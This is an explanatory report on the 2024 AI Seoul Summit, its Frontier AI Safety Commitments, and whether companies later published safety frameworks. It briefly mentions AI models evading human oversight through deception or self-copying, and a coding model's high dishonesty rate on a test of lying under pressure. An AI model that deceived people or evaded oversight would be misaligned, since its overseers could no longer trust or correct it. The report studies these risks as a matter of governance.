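# The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024: what was promised after Bletchley and what was done

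## What governments and companies agreed in Seoul

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It was the second in a series of international meetings on artificial intelligence that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. In Seoul, governments agreed on three joint texts, and 16 AI companies signed a fourth, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("the Commitments"). None of the four is a treaty or a law. They mainly cover frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time. In 2023, that meant systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4.

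### What Bletchley produced and what it left over

One of the Bletchley summit's three main results was *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union agreed to it on the first day. They acknowledged that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through misuse or because people fail to control them. They resolved to study the risks together, after which each country would build its own policies, but they took on no other specific duties.

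On the second day of the Bletchley summit, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and leading developers agreed on a plan for testing, which the UK Government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after release, and the companies agreed to support such tests on their next models. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, argued that companies should not "mark their own homework", according to the UK Government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. Britain launched a government-backed AI safety institute to test advanced AI and study its risks. The countries also backed a scientific report on frontier AI, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist.

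The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists "more ambitious policies" that participants agreed to revisit in South Korea and France. Several participants thought that voluntary promises would eventually need a legal footing. Some suggested "gates" that would require developers to prove a model safe before releasing it if it passed a certain level of capability. Others wanted governments to test models early in training, well before release. The testing plan was also running late. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of four major developers had not yet given the British institute the access they had promised, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

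The Seoul summit made the most progress on what companies should do as their models grow more capable, which had been the topic of a roundtable at Bletchley. Seven developers had published safety policies just before the Bletchley summit. According to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the roundtable's participants thought these policies had to develop further within "months, not years" and were "just the baseline", not a substitute for government standards.

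### Two sessions and three government texts

When the Bletchley summit closed, the plan was for South Korea to co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months. The Seoul summit was somewhat bigger. On 21 May, President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak chaired a session of leaders by video. On 22 May, Lee Jong-Ho, South Korea's science minister, and Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, led an in-person meeting of ministers in Seoul. According to the UK Government's official programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the second session included 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations, along with people from industry, universities and civil society.

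Leaders from Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU agreed on the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). They treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals, whereas Bletchley's agenda had centred on frontier risk. They supported creating and expanding AI safety institutes and called for national rules that can work alongside one another. The leaders "welcome" their own plan for cooperation between institutes but only "note" the companies' Commitments, which in diplomatic drafting falls short of endorsement.

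That plan for cooperation is the annex to the Declaration, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the same eleven parties agreed to. They expressed a "shared ambition" to develop an international network to speed up the science of AI safety. The steps "may include" exchanging information about models, monitoring incidents and building evaluations together. The parties also intended to make their testing methods compatible, so that institutes could interpret each other's results. They set no budget, membership rules or starting date.

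Ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted the Ministerial Statement the next day. It is the longest of the three texts reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and has the most detail on risk. The ministers recognised that it was their job to establish frameworks for managing frontier risks at home, and to promote credible outside evaluation of models that could pose severe risks. Their two examples of severe risk were a model that meaningfully helps non-state groups to obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model that can evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration"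 before the next summit, in France.

The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as an agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds". The ministers themselves wrote more loosely of a plan to collaborate and an ambition to have proposals ready. Much of the rest of their statement deals with innovation and inclusivity, including computing resources for small firms, low-power chips, education and help for developing countries.

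The ministers also took note of the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, the first product of Bengio's commission, and looked forward to a final version before the French summit. Separately, 14 companies joined the *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024, "The World and Japan" Database), a broader pledge on responsible development, innovation and equal access. Cisco joined in August.

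### What China did

| Text | Date | Parties | China's government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Agreed |
| Bletchley testing statement | 2 November 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and companies | Not a party |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Not a party |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Attended, did not sign |

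China's government thus agreed to one text at Bletchley and none at Seoul. This was a smaller change than it appears, because the ten countries behind the Seoul Declaration were the same ten behind the Bletchley testing statement, and the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting at both summits, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, describes China as refraining from signing the Seoul Declaration, which is slightly odd wording because China was not invited to the meeting that adopted it.

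The main change from Bletchley was in which countries signed the Ministerial Statement. Chinese officials attended and joined the discussion of safety, but China did not sign, The Independent reported. The UK Government gave no reason in its announcement and spoke of continued engagement. A Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, had signed the Commitments the day before the ministers met, and China signed the statement issued at the next summit, in Paris. Brazil and Ireland, both parties to the Bletchley Declaration, are also absent from the list of signatories, though the EU signed and Ireland is a member. Mexico and New Zealand signed in Seoul but had not joined the Bletchley Declaration.

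### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The first 16 signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States; Cohere from Canada; Mistral AI from France; Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates; and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK Government added four more companies to the list on 7 February 2025: Magic and NVIDIA from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.ai from China (MLex, 2025).

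Every signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, three days after four late signatories were listed. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its frontier models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, traces the idea to METR's own proposal in 2023 and a first pilot that September. Much of a typical framework consists of "if-then commitments", as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls them, under which the company takes certain steps if a model reaches a certain level of capability.

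The Commitments have eight numbered paragraphs, the first five of which deal with managing risk. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has a copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Under paragraph I, companies promise to assess the risks of their models throughout the models' lives. This always includes an assessment before deployment, but assessments before and during training are required only when "appropriate". Companies should look at what a model can do, where people will use it and how well the existing safeguards work. They should also consider results from independent evaluators and governments "as appropriate".

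Under Paragraph II, companies set thresholds, which are levels fixed in advance at which a severe risk counts as intolerable unless the company adequately reduces it. Companies must also check whether a model has breached a threshold and monitor how close it is to doing so. They should explain how they chose the thresholds and give examples of situations that would be intolerable. The governments of the countries where the companies have their headquarters should have some input "as appropriate".

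A footnote lets companies define a threshold by what the model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model, as long as it is possible to tell whether the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI bases its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk on capability, specifically whether the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The comparable threshold at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is based on consequences and depends on whether the model's help adds expected harm "at severe scale".

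Expected harm is a product of three numbers, which Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write for each route of attack as

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success.

A model might make attacks much easier but add little expected harm if few people attempt them. Anterola and colleagues found that, for this reason, the same model could meet OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity without triggering Google DeepMind's. Paragraph II allows both kinds of threshold.

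Under Paragraph III, companies explain how they will choose and apply mitigations, the measures that reduce a risk. The paragraph's examples are changes to how a model behaves and strong security for unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its owner's permission.

Paragraph IV contains the strongest language. Companies promise to set out in advance what they will do if a model's risks reach a threshold, and to continue developing or deploying it only if they judge that the risk remaining after mitigation would stay below that threshold. "In the extreme", if no mitigation can achieve this, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This halt promise covers development as well as release, so it is broader than a promise to keep a dangerous product off the market.

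Under paragraph V, companies commit to keep investing in their ability to meet the earlier commitments and to contribute to emerging standards. Under paragraph VI, they commit to hold themselves accountable internally by assigning roles, responsibilities and enough resources.

In paragraph VII, companies promise to be open with the public about how they carry out the other commitments. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share the withheld detail with trusted actors such as their home governments "as appropriate", a phrase used four times in the eight paragraphs. In paragraph VIII, they promise to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the company's risks and its adherence to its own framework,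 so under a literal reading a company could comply by saying that none of them take part.

Alongside the eight paragraphs, the signatories affirmed a list of existing good practices, including red-teaming (hiring people to attack a model to find its weaknesses), protection against insider threats, and ways for users to tell whether sound or images come from AI.

### One model, followed through paragraphs II to IV

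Suppose a company's published framework says the risk is intolerable if a model would enable someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known biological weapon. One of the thresholds Anthropic had in force in 2025 was close to this. Halfway through training, a new model does much better than the last one on the company's tests of laboratory questions. Under paragraph II, the company is already supposed to be monitoring how close the model is to the threshold. After training, the company runs a trial in which volunteers plan the steps of a harmless but similar procedure. Those with the model do far better than those with only a search engine, and the company concludes that the model without safeguards is over the threshold.

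This does not yet trigger the promise to halt, because a risk counts as intolerable only if the company fails to reduce it. Under paragraph III, the company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds a filter to block what the training misses, and moves the weights to better-guarded servers. It then hires red-teamers to defeat these measures. Say they extract a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts. If the company judges the remaining risk to be below the threshold, paragraph IV lets it release the model.

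If one tester instead finds a trick that works nearly every time, the company has to fix the flaw and test again. If it cannot find a fix, it must not deploy the model or develop it further.

The same model could pass if it is offered as an online service but fail if it can be downloaded. The filter stays in place when people can reach the model only through the company's own service, but users can strip out the safeguards if the company publishes the weights. Anterola and colleagues account for this by multiplying harm by a factor that is 1 for access through a public service, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights.

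The company wrote the threshold, designed the trial, and decides whether one success in a thousand is few enough. The Commitments set no maximum rate and do not require an outside body to confirm the company's judgement.

The company may also change its threshold. The signatories say at the start of the commitments that their approaches "may evolve", and that they will publish any changes and their reasons. So the company in the example could raise its threshold in the week its model crossed the old one, announce this with an explanation, and argue that it was keeping its word. The signatories justify such changes by the developing state of the science, which would hardly cover a change made to catch up with a competitor. But they did not appoint anyone to judge why a company had made a change.

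## Two readings of Seoul: concrete progress or dilution

Opinion on the Seoul summit split as soon as it opened. Supporters thought the Commitments had turned Bletchley's general worries into promises that outsiders could check. Critics thought governments had let companies write their own rules, and some added that the wider agenda had drawn attention away from severe risks.

### The case for the Commitments

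The Bletchley texts required little of any particular company, whereas the Commitments had named signatories, a deadline and a conditional promise to halt development or deployment. The signatories also extended beyond the United States and its usual partners to include companies from China and the United Arab Emirates. Sunak called this a world first and a precedent for global standards in the UK government press release announcing the Commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

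Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, made three testable predictions there. He expected the Commitments to speed up the creation of shared standards, help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough, and support better-informed policy. His reasoning was presumably that once companies publish their thresholds and procedures, outsiders can compare them and see which companies lag, and legislators can borrow the best parts.

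Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, thought it vital to get international agreement on the "red lines" beyond which AI development would be unacceptably dangerous without adequate mitigation. She was excited that so many companies had agreed to set out such lines. But the Commitments let each company draw its own, which is somewhat different from international agreement. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, addressed this difficulty more directly. He argued that thresholds need to be interoperable, so that one developer's precautions also protect everyone else.

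Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought the Commitments established that the major companies agreed on basic standards, which would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Yoshua Bengio welcomed the halt promise and the steps towards transparency, but said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany a voluntary commitment. Over half of the people quoted in the press release represented the signatories or the host governments, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence. Bengio's caveat is more informative because he made it in a release meant to celebrate the agreement.

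*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025), a policy memo written shortly before the Paris summit, made a fuller argument for the summits. It argued that regular meetings with heads of government push companies to have something ready by a fixed date, and that the summits had given safety teams inside companies more influence. It gave no example of this second effect, which would be hard to observe from outside. The two camps overlapped more than the public argument suggested. Garfinkel and Bengio were among the memo's 30 authors, but so was Imane Bello of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, who had criticised the Commitments for being voluntary.

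### The case against voluntary rules

Governments should establish enforcement powers before detailed standards, argued Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*. He was disputing a common defence of voluntary promises, that governments can add enforcement later. He pointed to medicines, where governments first made companies win approval before selling a drug and gave regulators the power to refuse. Detailed standards of evidence then developed under that power. AI companies, by contrast, can walk away from talks whenever they like. If governments wait, Davies argued, they may find that industry has already written most of the rules and that they have no leverage to change them.

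This argument holds even if every company acts in good faith, so it is harder to answer than most complaints about the Commitments. It also directly challenges Hendrycks's claim. Both men expected the Commitments to shape later law, but Davies thought that was a reason to worry.

Adam Cantwell-Corn of the campaign group Connected by Data called self-regulation "a classic play by powerful industries" to stave off mandatory rules. TechRepublic's *4 Key Takeaways on AI Safety Standards and Regulations* (2024) reported that Fran Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, objected to companies deciding both what is dangerous and what to do about it. Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, noted that the announcement mentioned no consequences for a company that broke its commitments.

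Some people disliked the Commitments but did not want a law in their place. Jamie Moles of the cybersecurity firm ExtraHop pointed out that OpenAI had just disbanded its team on long-term risks, about a year after creating it. But he doubted that politicians understood the problem well enough to regulate it, and preferred to wait and see whether companies would give specific cases of holding back a model.

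Critics could also point to the number of governments that signed. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* compares 29 signatories at Bletchley with 11 at Seoul. But the 11 were only the leaders' group, and the fairer comparison is with the Ministerial Statement, which had a net loss of one country. The absence of China's signature was still a real loss, because Chinese companies were among the few outside the United States building frontier models.

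Computer Weekly judged that the Seoul Declaration mainly repeated what governments had already agreed at Bletchley. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada noted the lack of clear regulatory targets and of criteria for assessing safety. Both criticisms are fair for the leaders' text but less so for the ministers' text, which described particular severe risks and planned work on thresholds.

### The dispute over pre-release testing

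The critics' best evidence was what companies did in the six months before Seoul. If companies had ignored a promise made at Bletchley, there was little reason to trust them to keep a longer list of promises.

What the companies had promised at Bletchley is hard to establish. Sunak announced there that governments and companies would work together on testing new models before release. A week later, ministers welcomed commitments from the companies present to work with the British AI safety institute "to allow for pre-deployment testing", according to the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The UK Government's published statement on testing is vaguer and contains no commitment by any company to give a particular model to a particular tester.

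The disagreement became public in February 2024. According to China Daily, people close to the companies told the Financial Times that the institute's tests did not legally oblige the companies to change or delay a product, and they urged the institute to work faster. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied that companies had agreed governments should test their models before release, and that the institute was putting this into practice.

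Politico's report in April identified OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as the three developers that had not given the institute access before release. Google DeepMind had given it access. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, reported the companies' replies in its newsletter. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". His company had released its Claude 3 model without giving the institute time to test it. Meta's spokesperson argued that American companies should only have to follow American regulations. People at other labs worried about leaks of intellectual property and slower releases.

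The newsletter concluded that nobody should rely on AI companies to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests, and that such commitments should become law. Some readers then asked whether the companies had made any commitment in the first place. They could find no published text with specific promises, and the Center rewrote the newsletter's opening paragraph to describe the evidence more clearly.

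The institute itself was more positive. In May, the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, published under the institute's earlier name, mentioned tests on one frontier model before its release and "real engagement" from leading companies. Clark was also much more positive in another 2024 remark, quoted in *From Turing to Tomorrow*. He recalled that when it was time for tests, Anthropic gave the institute access, and the institute ran them at large scale almost at once.

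On this evidence, three companies probably did not do what Sunak had told the public to expect, at least in the first six months, but nobody has shown that they broke a written promise. The Bletchley text gives Meta some support, because governments there accepted a role in testing models developed within their own countries, and Meta does not develop its models mainly under British jurisdiction.

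Seoul's organisers fixed part of this problem. The Commitments are public, with a list of signatories and a date, so a company that published nothing would find it hard to deny having promised to. But the organisers did not obtain a firmer promise on access, since companies need only consider the results of outside tests "as appropriate". A spokesperson for the British technology department said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary promises were enough, given the trouble over access.

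### Whose agenda was too narrow?

Critics of the agenda wanted opposite things. CSIS found "some merit" in the charge that adding other topics had diluted what made Bletchley unusual among the many international meetings on AI. It still credited Seoul with the spread of AI safety institutes and the plan to link them. Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel, similarly thought the Commitments demonstrated the value of "focused" safety summits.

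More than 100civil society groups, including trade unions, had called Bletchley a missed opportunity because its narrow focus excluded workers and others whom AI already affected. To them a broader agenda was an improvement. Even Cantwell-Corn, who found nothing to praise in the Commitments, thought the main positive of Seoul was its greater attention to known harms. He pointed to a new British programme, worth £8.5 million, of research grants on "systemic" safety, meaning the effects of AI on society as a whole.

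Although inclusion was on the summit's agenda, six South Korean organisations complained the day before that the organisers had not invited groups critical of the government's AI policy. Their *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* (2024), issued by the Korean lawyers' association Minbyun, called for binding international rules and a forum open to all countries, rather than "an elite club of a few developed countries". Davies likewise thought the shortage of unions and civil society groups at Bletchley had "not necessarily been remedied". Geoffrey Cain, a writer on Chinese surveillance, raised a different objection, telling The Washington Times (2024) that company pledges could not settle the struggle between democracies and authoritarian governments over advanced AI.

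### Paris and New Delhi

The next two summits show what a much wider agenda looked like.

| Summit | Official title | Main themes | Signatories of the broadest government text | Treatment of safety in that text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Frontier risk | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, UK and China | Warns of possible catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | 27 countries and the EU, including the US and UK but not China | Gives examples of severe risk and plans work on thresholds |
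| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Public-interest AI, work, culture, trust, governance | 58 countries and two regional bodies, including China but not the US or UK | One short paragraph on trust and safety |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Access, adoption, development | 88 countries and organisations at first, including the US, UK and China | General support for secure and trustworthy AI |

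In Paris, signatories commended the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there, according to the text and list published by the Prime Minister of Canada. They undertook to keep addressing only one risk, to "information integrity", and the text does not mention thresholds for severe risk. Britain's government refused to sign partly because it wanted more on national security. The American government reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. Companies had expected to discuss their safety frameworks in Paris, but none presented one, and several used the event to launch products. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity", the same phrase that civil society groups had used about Bletchley for nearly the opposite reason.

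The New Delhi summit brought back the American and British governments. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes two new promises that companies made there: to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, and to test models better in languages and cultures that developers tend to neglect. Neither promise deals with severe risk. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people had discussed loss of control and national security more urgently than ever in the corridors, but that these risks "didn't make it to the official outcome".

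Defenders of a wider agenda say it keeps more countries involved. Many governments have no frontier developers and care mostly about whether their citizens will benefit from AI, so a summit solely about severe risks gives them little reason to attend. The numbers of signatories in Paris and New Delhi fit this argument, but Seoul added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda and had slightly fewer signatories than Bletchley. In Paris, some of the added themes were part of the reason the United States, home to nine of the first 16 companies to sign the Commitments, did not sign.

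Signing a declaration is also a poor measure of a country's involvement. China endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but a participant described Chinese attendance as "almost nonexistent" because the summit clashed with the Chinese New Year, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*. The wider summits still gave safety research a platform, and Bengio presented his latest scientific report in New Delhi, as Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) recounts. But there is little sign that the extra countries agreed to anything more on severe risk in return for the broader agenda.

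Seoul deserves little of the blame for what followed. Governments had chosen France as a future host while at Bletchley, before anyone widened the agenda, and by the time of the Seoul summit French officials were already telling CSIS that safety would be one of five topics. Velasco and colleagues classed Seoul as a summit on advanced AI that added the technology's opportunities to its risks, whereas Paris took in issues with no special connection to the most capable systems. They proposed splitting the series into a small track on advanced AI and an open track on the public interest. The small track would potentially include China and India, unlike the leaders' session in Seoul.

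The charge of dilution therefore fits Paris and New Delhi much better than Seoul, where ministers were more specific about severe risks than they had been at Bletchley. The objection that the promises were voluntary is more serious, and its force depends on what companies and governments did afterwards. If companies published usable thresholds and held to them even when it was against their interests, Garfinkel's predictions look right. If they missed the deadline, or loosened their rules when competitors caught up, Davies was right about who had the leverage. Whether governments went on to regulate matters just as much, because Bengio and Hendrycks defended the Commitments as a step towards regulation.

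Companies may also have kept their promises for reasons that had little to do with Seoul. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had safety frameworks before the summit, so their frameworks do not show whether it had any influence. Better evidence would come from the other 13 original signatories, especially any that had shown no sign of writing a framework before May 2024, and from later laws that adopted the Commitments' terms.

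## Whether companies kept their promises

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ten were among the original 16 signatories, and two, Magic and NVIDIA, had signed later. The remaining eight had not published one, although every signatory had promised to do so by February 2025.

METR found nothing to list from six of the eight companies: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. The other two are borderline. IBM summarised its existing governance practices but included no framework for severe risks. Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or another gadget. A generous count could include Samsung, bringing the total to 13, but models small enough for a phone are rarely frontier models.

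Not every company with a framework said when it would halt both development and deployment, the two activities covered by Paragraph IV of the Commitments. METR compared the 12 frameworks and checked separately for conditions under which a company would stop each activity. Only six companies set conditions for both.

| Position in December 2025 | Original signatories | Late signatories |
|---|---|---|
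| Framework with conditions for halting development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | None |
| Framework with conditions for halting deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI | None |
| Framework with conditions for halting development only | None | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Framework with neither | Cohere | None |
| Related document that METR does not count | IBM, Samsung | None |
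| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.ai |

Cohere's framework deals with harms such as malware, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are quite different from the severe risks that ministers described in Seoul.

The companies that published a framework were less geographically diverse than the full group of signatories, whose wide spread Sunak had celebrated. Nine of the 11 American signatories published one, but only three of the nine from elsewhere did. None of the three Chinese signatories published one.

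### The deadline and the counts since

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the original 16 signatories nine days after the deadline. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The ten include Meta, which had published a framework the week before the Paris summit, because the Midas Project graded what the frameworks contained as well as whether they existed.

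xAI had only a draft at the deadline. It was eight pages long and consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an analysis for the Midas Project. xAI then missed a deadline it had set itself for the final version, as 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* recounts, and published a fuller framework in August 2025.

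Watchdogs checked whether companies had kept their promises because governments had not arranged any checks, and the Paris summit's programme included no follow-up, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank.

The total does not seem to have risen since December 2025. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, still counted 12 companies in March 2026. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urged Mistral and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) to publish a full framework.

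Counts of companies with published frameworks differ mainly because of Z.ai, and twelve, which excludes it, is the safer count. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed Z.ai's framework as published, with implementation in progress, while METR listed the company as having none. By July 2026, the institute also described Z.ai as having no published framework. Z.ai is unlikely to have withdrawn one in between. The institute's 2025 entries relied at least partly on companies' survey answers, so Z.ai may have been describing an internal document or one still in preparation. Its grade for safety frameworks was a D- in both the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the 2026 edition, which suggests that the reviewers' evidence had hardly changed.

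### Did Seoul cause the frameworks?

In August 2024, METR compared only three frameworks, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had before Seoul. Seven of the other 13 original signatories later published their own: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI.

Several of the seven published close to the February 2025 deadline, which suggests that the deadline influenced them. Without it, a company would have had no particular reason to finish that month, and xAI would have had even less reason to publish a document full of placeholders. The British AI safety institute also kept up some pressure between the two summits. It planned a conference for about 100 people in November 2024 and asked signatories to submit their existing and draft frameworks, according to UK AISI's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*.

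This is good evidence that Seoul affected when companies published, but weaker evidence that they would otherwise have published nothing. The idea was spreading before the summit, and Williams and Freund note that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Companies could also see that laws requiring such documents might be coming, and xAI published its final version only a month before California passed such a law.

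Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba Cloud, two leading Chinese developers that did not sign, had a published framework in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. But neither did Mistral or Z.ai, which had signed. Comparing the two groups is only a rough test of whether signing made a difference, because companies chose whether to sign, and those already planning a framework risked less by promising one.

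Seoul may have had some influence beyond its signatories. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that domestic safety commitments by Chinese AI companies closely resembled the Seoul text, including on red-teaming, transparency and internal organisation. The similar wording could also come from a common source, and it has not yet led the Chinese signatories to publish frameworks. Overall, Seoul probably led most of the seven companies to act sooner and may have been decisive for a few, most plausibly xAI.

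### What the frameworks commit companies to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, addressing them with safeguards, and governance (who makes decisions and who checks them).

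Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low, but the study set a high standard, since the older industries have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues also scored only what companies had written down, so a company with careful practices but a document with little detail would score badly.

A fairer standard is what competitors already do. Stelling and colleagues combined the best score any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all these practices would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the combined best was 75% and the median 20%. Companies can copy governance practices from other industries, but seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. In risk analysis the combined best was only 39%, perhaps because some necessary methods do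 not exist yet. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, although setting thresholds is the core of paragraph II.

Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Several also measured risk relative to competitors. When Meta assessed its open-weight coding model, Code World Model, under its framework, it compared the model with others that people could already download and judged that releasing it was unlikely to add much risk. This comparison is sensible for a single release, but if every company makes it, each new model raises the baseline for the next, and the total risk can grow a great deal without any company crossing a threshold.

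Garfinkel had predicted that the Commitments would help the public judge whether companies were doing enough, and he was partly right. Because companies had published documents, SaferAI could compare them, but it found many of the promises too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

### xAI's measurable limit

xAI's framework of August 2025 had a limit that outsiders could check. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the company's criterion for deploying a system was a dishonesty rate "of less than 1 out of 2" on a test called MASK. The test compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. xAI placed the limit under the risk of losing control of AI, on the reasoning that a tendency to deceive could make such a loss more likely.

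xAI's safety framework was dated 20 August 2025. Six days later, the company published *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), for a model designed to write code as an agent, reading and editing files and running commands. The card reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on the MASK benchmark, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique that quotes it. In the card, xAI argued that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than its main model, Grok 4. xAI also expected few people to use the model as a general assistant, so it concluded that the MASK results "do not currently pose serious concerns".

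The sentence that sets the limit has no exception for coding models, so on its plain wording xAI violated its policy. Gallagher also points out that loss of control is arguably a greater worry with a model that acts on a computer than with one that only chats. In *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, a report for The Information, Drew likewise concluded from company documents that xAI had violated its policy.

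It is less clear how much this mattered for safety. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. If so, xAI broke a rule that was doing little good. Numerical limits can still be useful, though. Outsiders caught the problem within weeks because they had a number to compare, and it would have been much harder to catch a company that hadn't set one.

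xAI kept the limit for a while. It appears again in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, and Gallagher reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under it at 49%. By xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective on 30 June, the limit had gone, and so had a second one, under which models could answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI put no other numbers in their place and gave no specific reason for removing them. It now promises to go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable".

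The new wording covers development, which METR had found missing from xAI's earlier framework, and in that respect it is closer to paragraph IV. But it is further from paragraph II, which calls for checkable thresholds.

Disputes about other companies have centred on wording. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as "High" in cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework this classification required safeguards against misaligned behaviour by the model, and that OpenAI did not show it had met the required standard. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it admitted it had no robust way to measure. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler found the wording unambiguous.

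The same month, Google released an update to its "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, then that Google had carried out additional ones. These accounts come from a critic, the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter oversight. No independent body exists to settle such disputes before a release.

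### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

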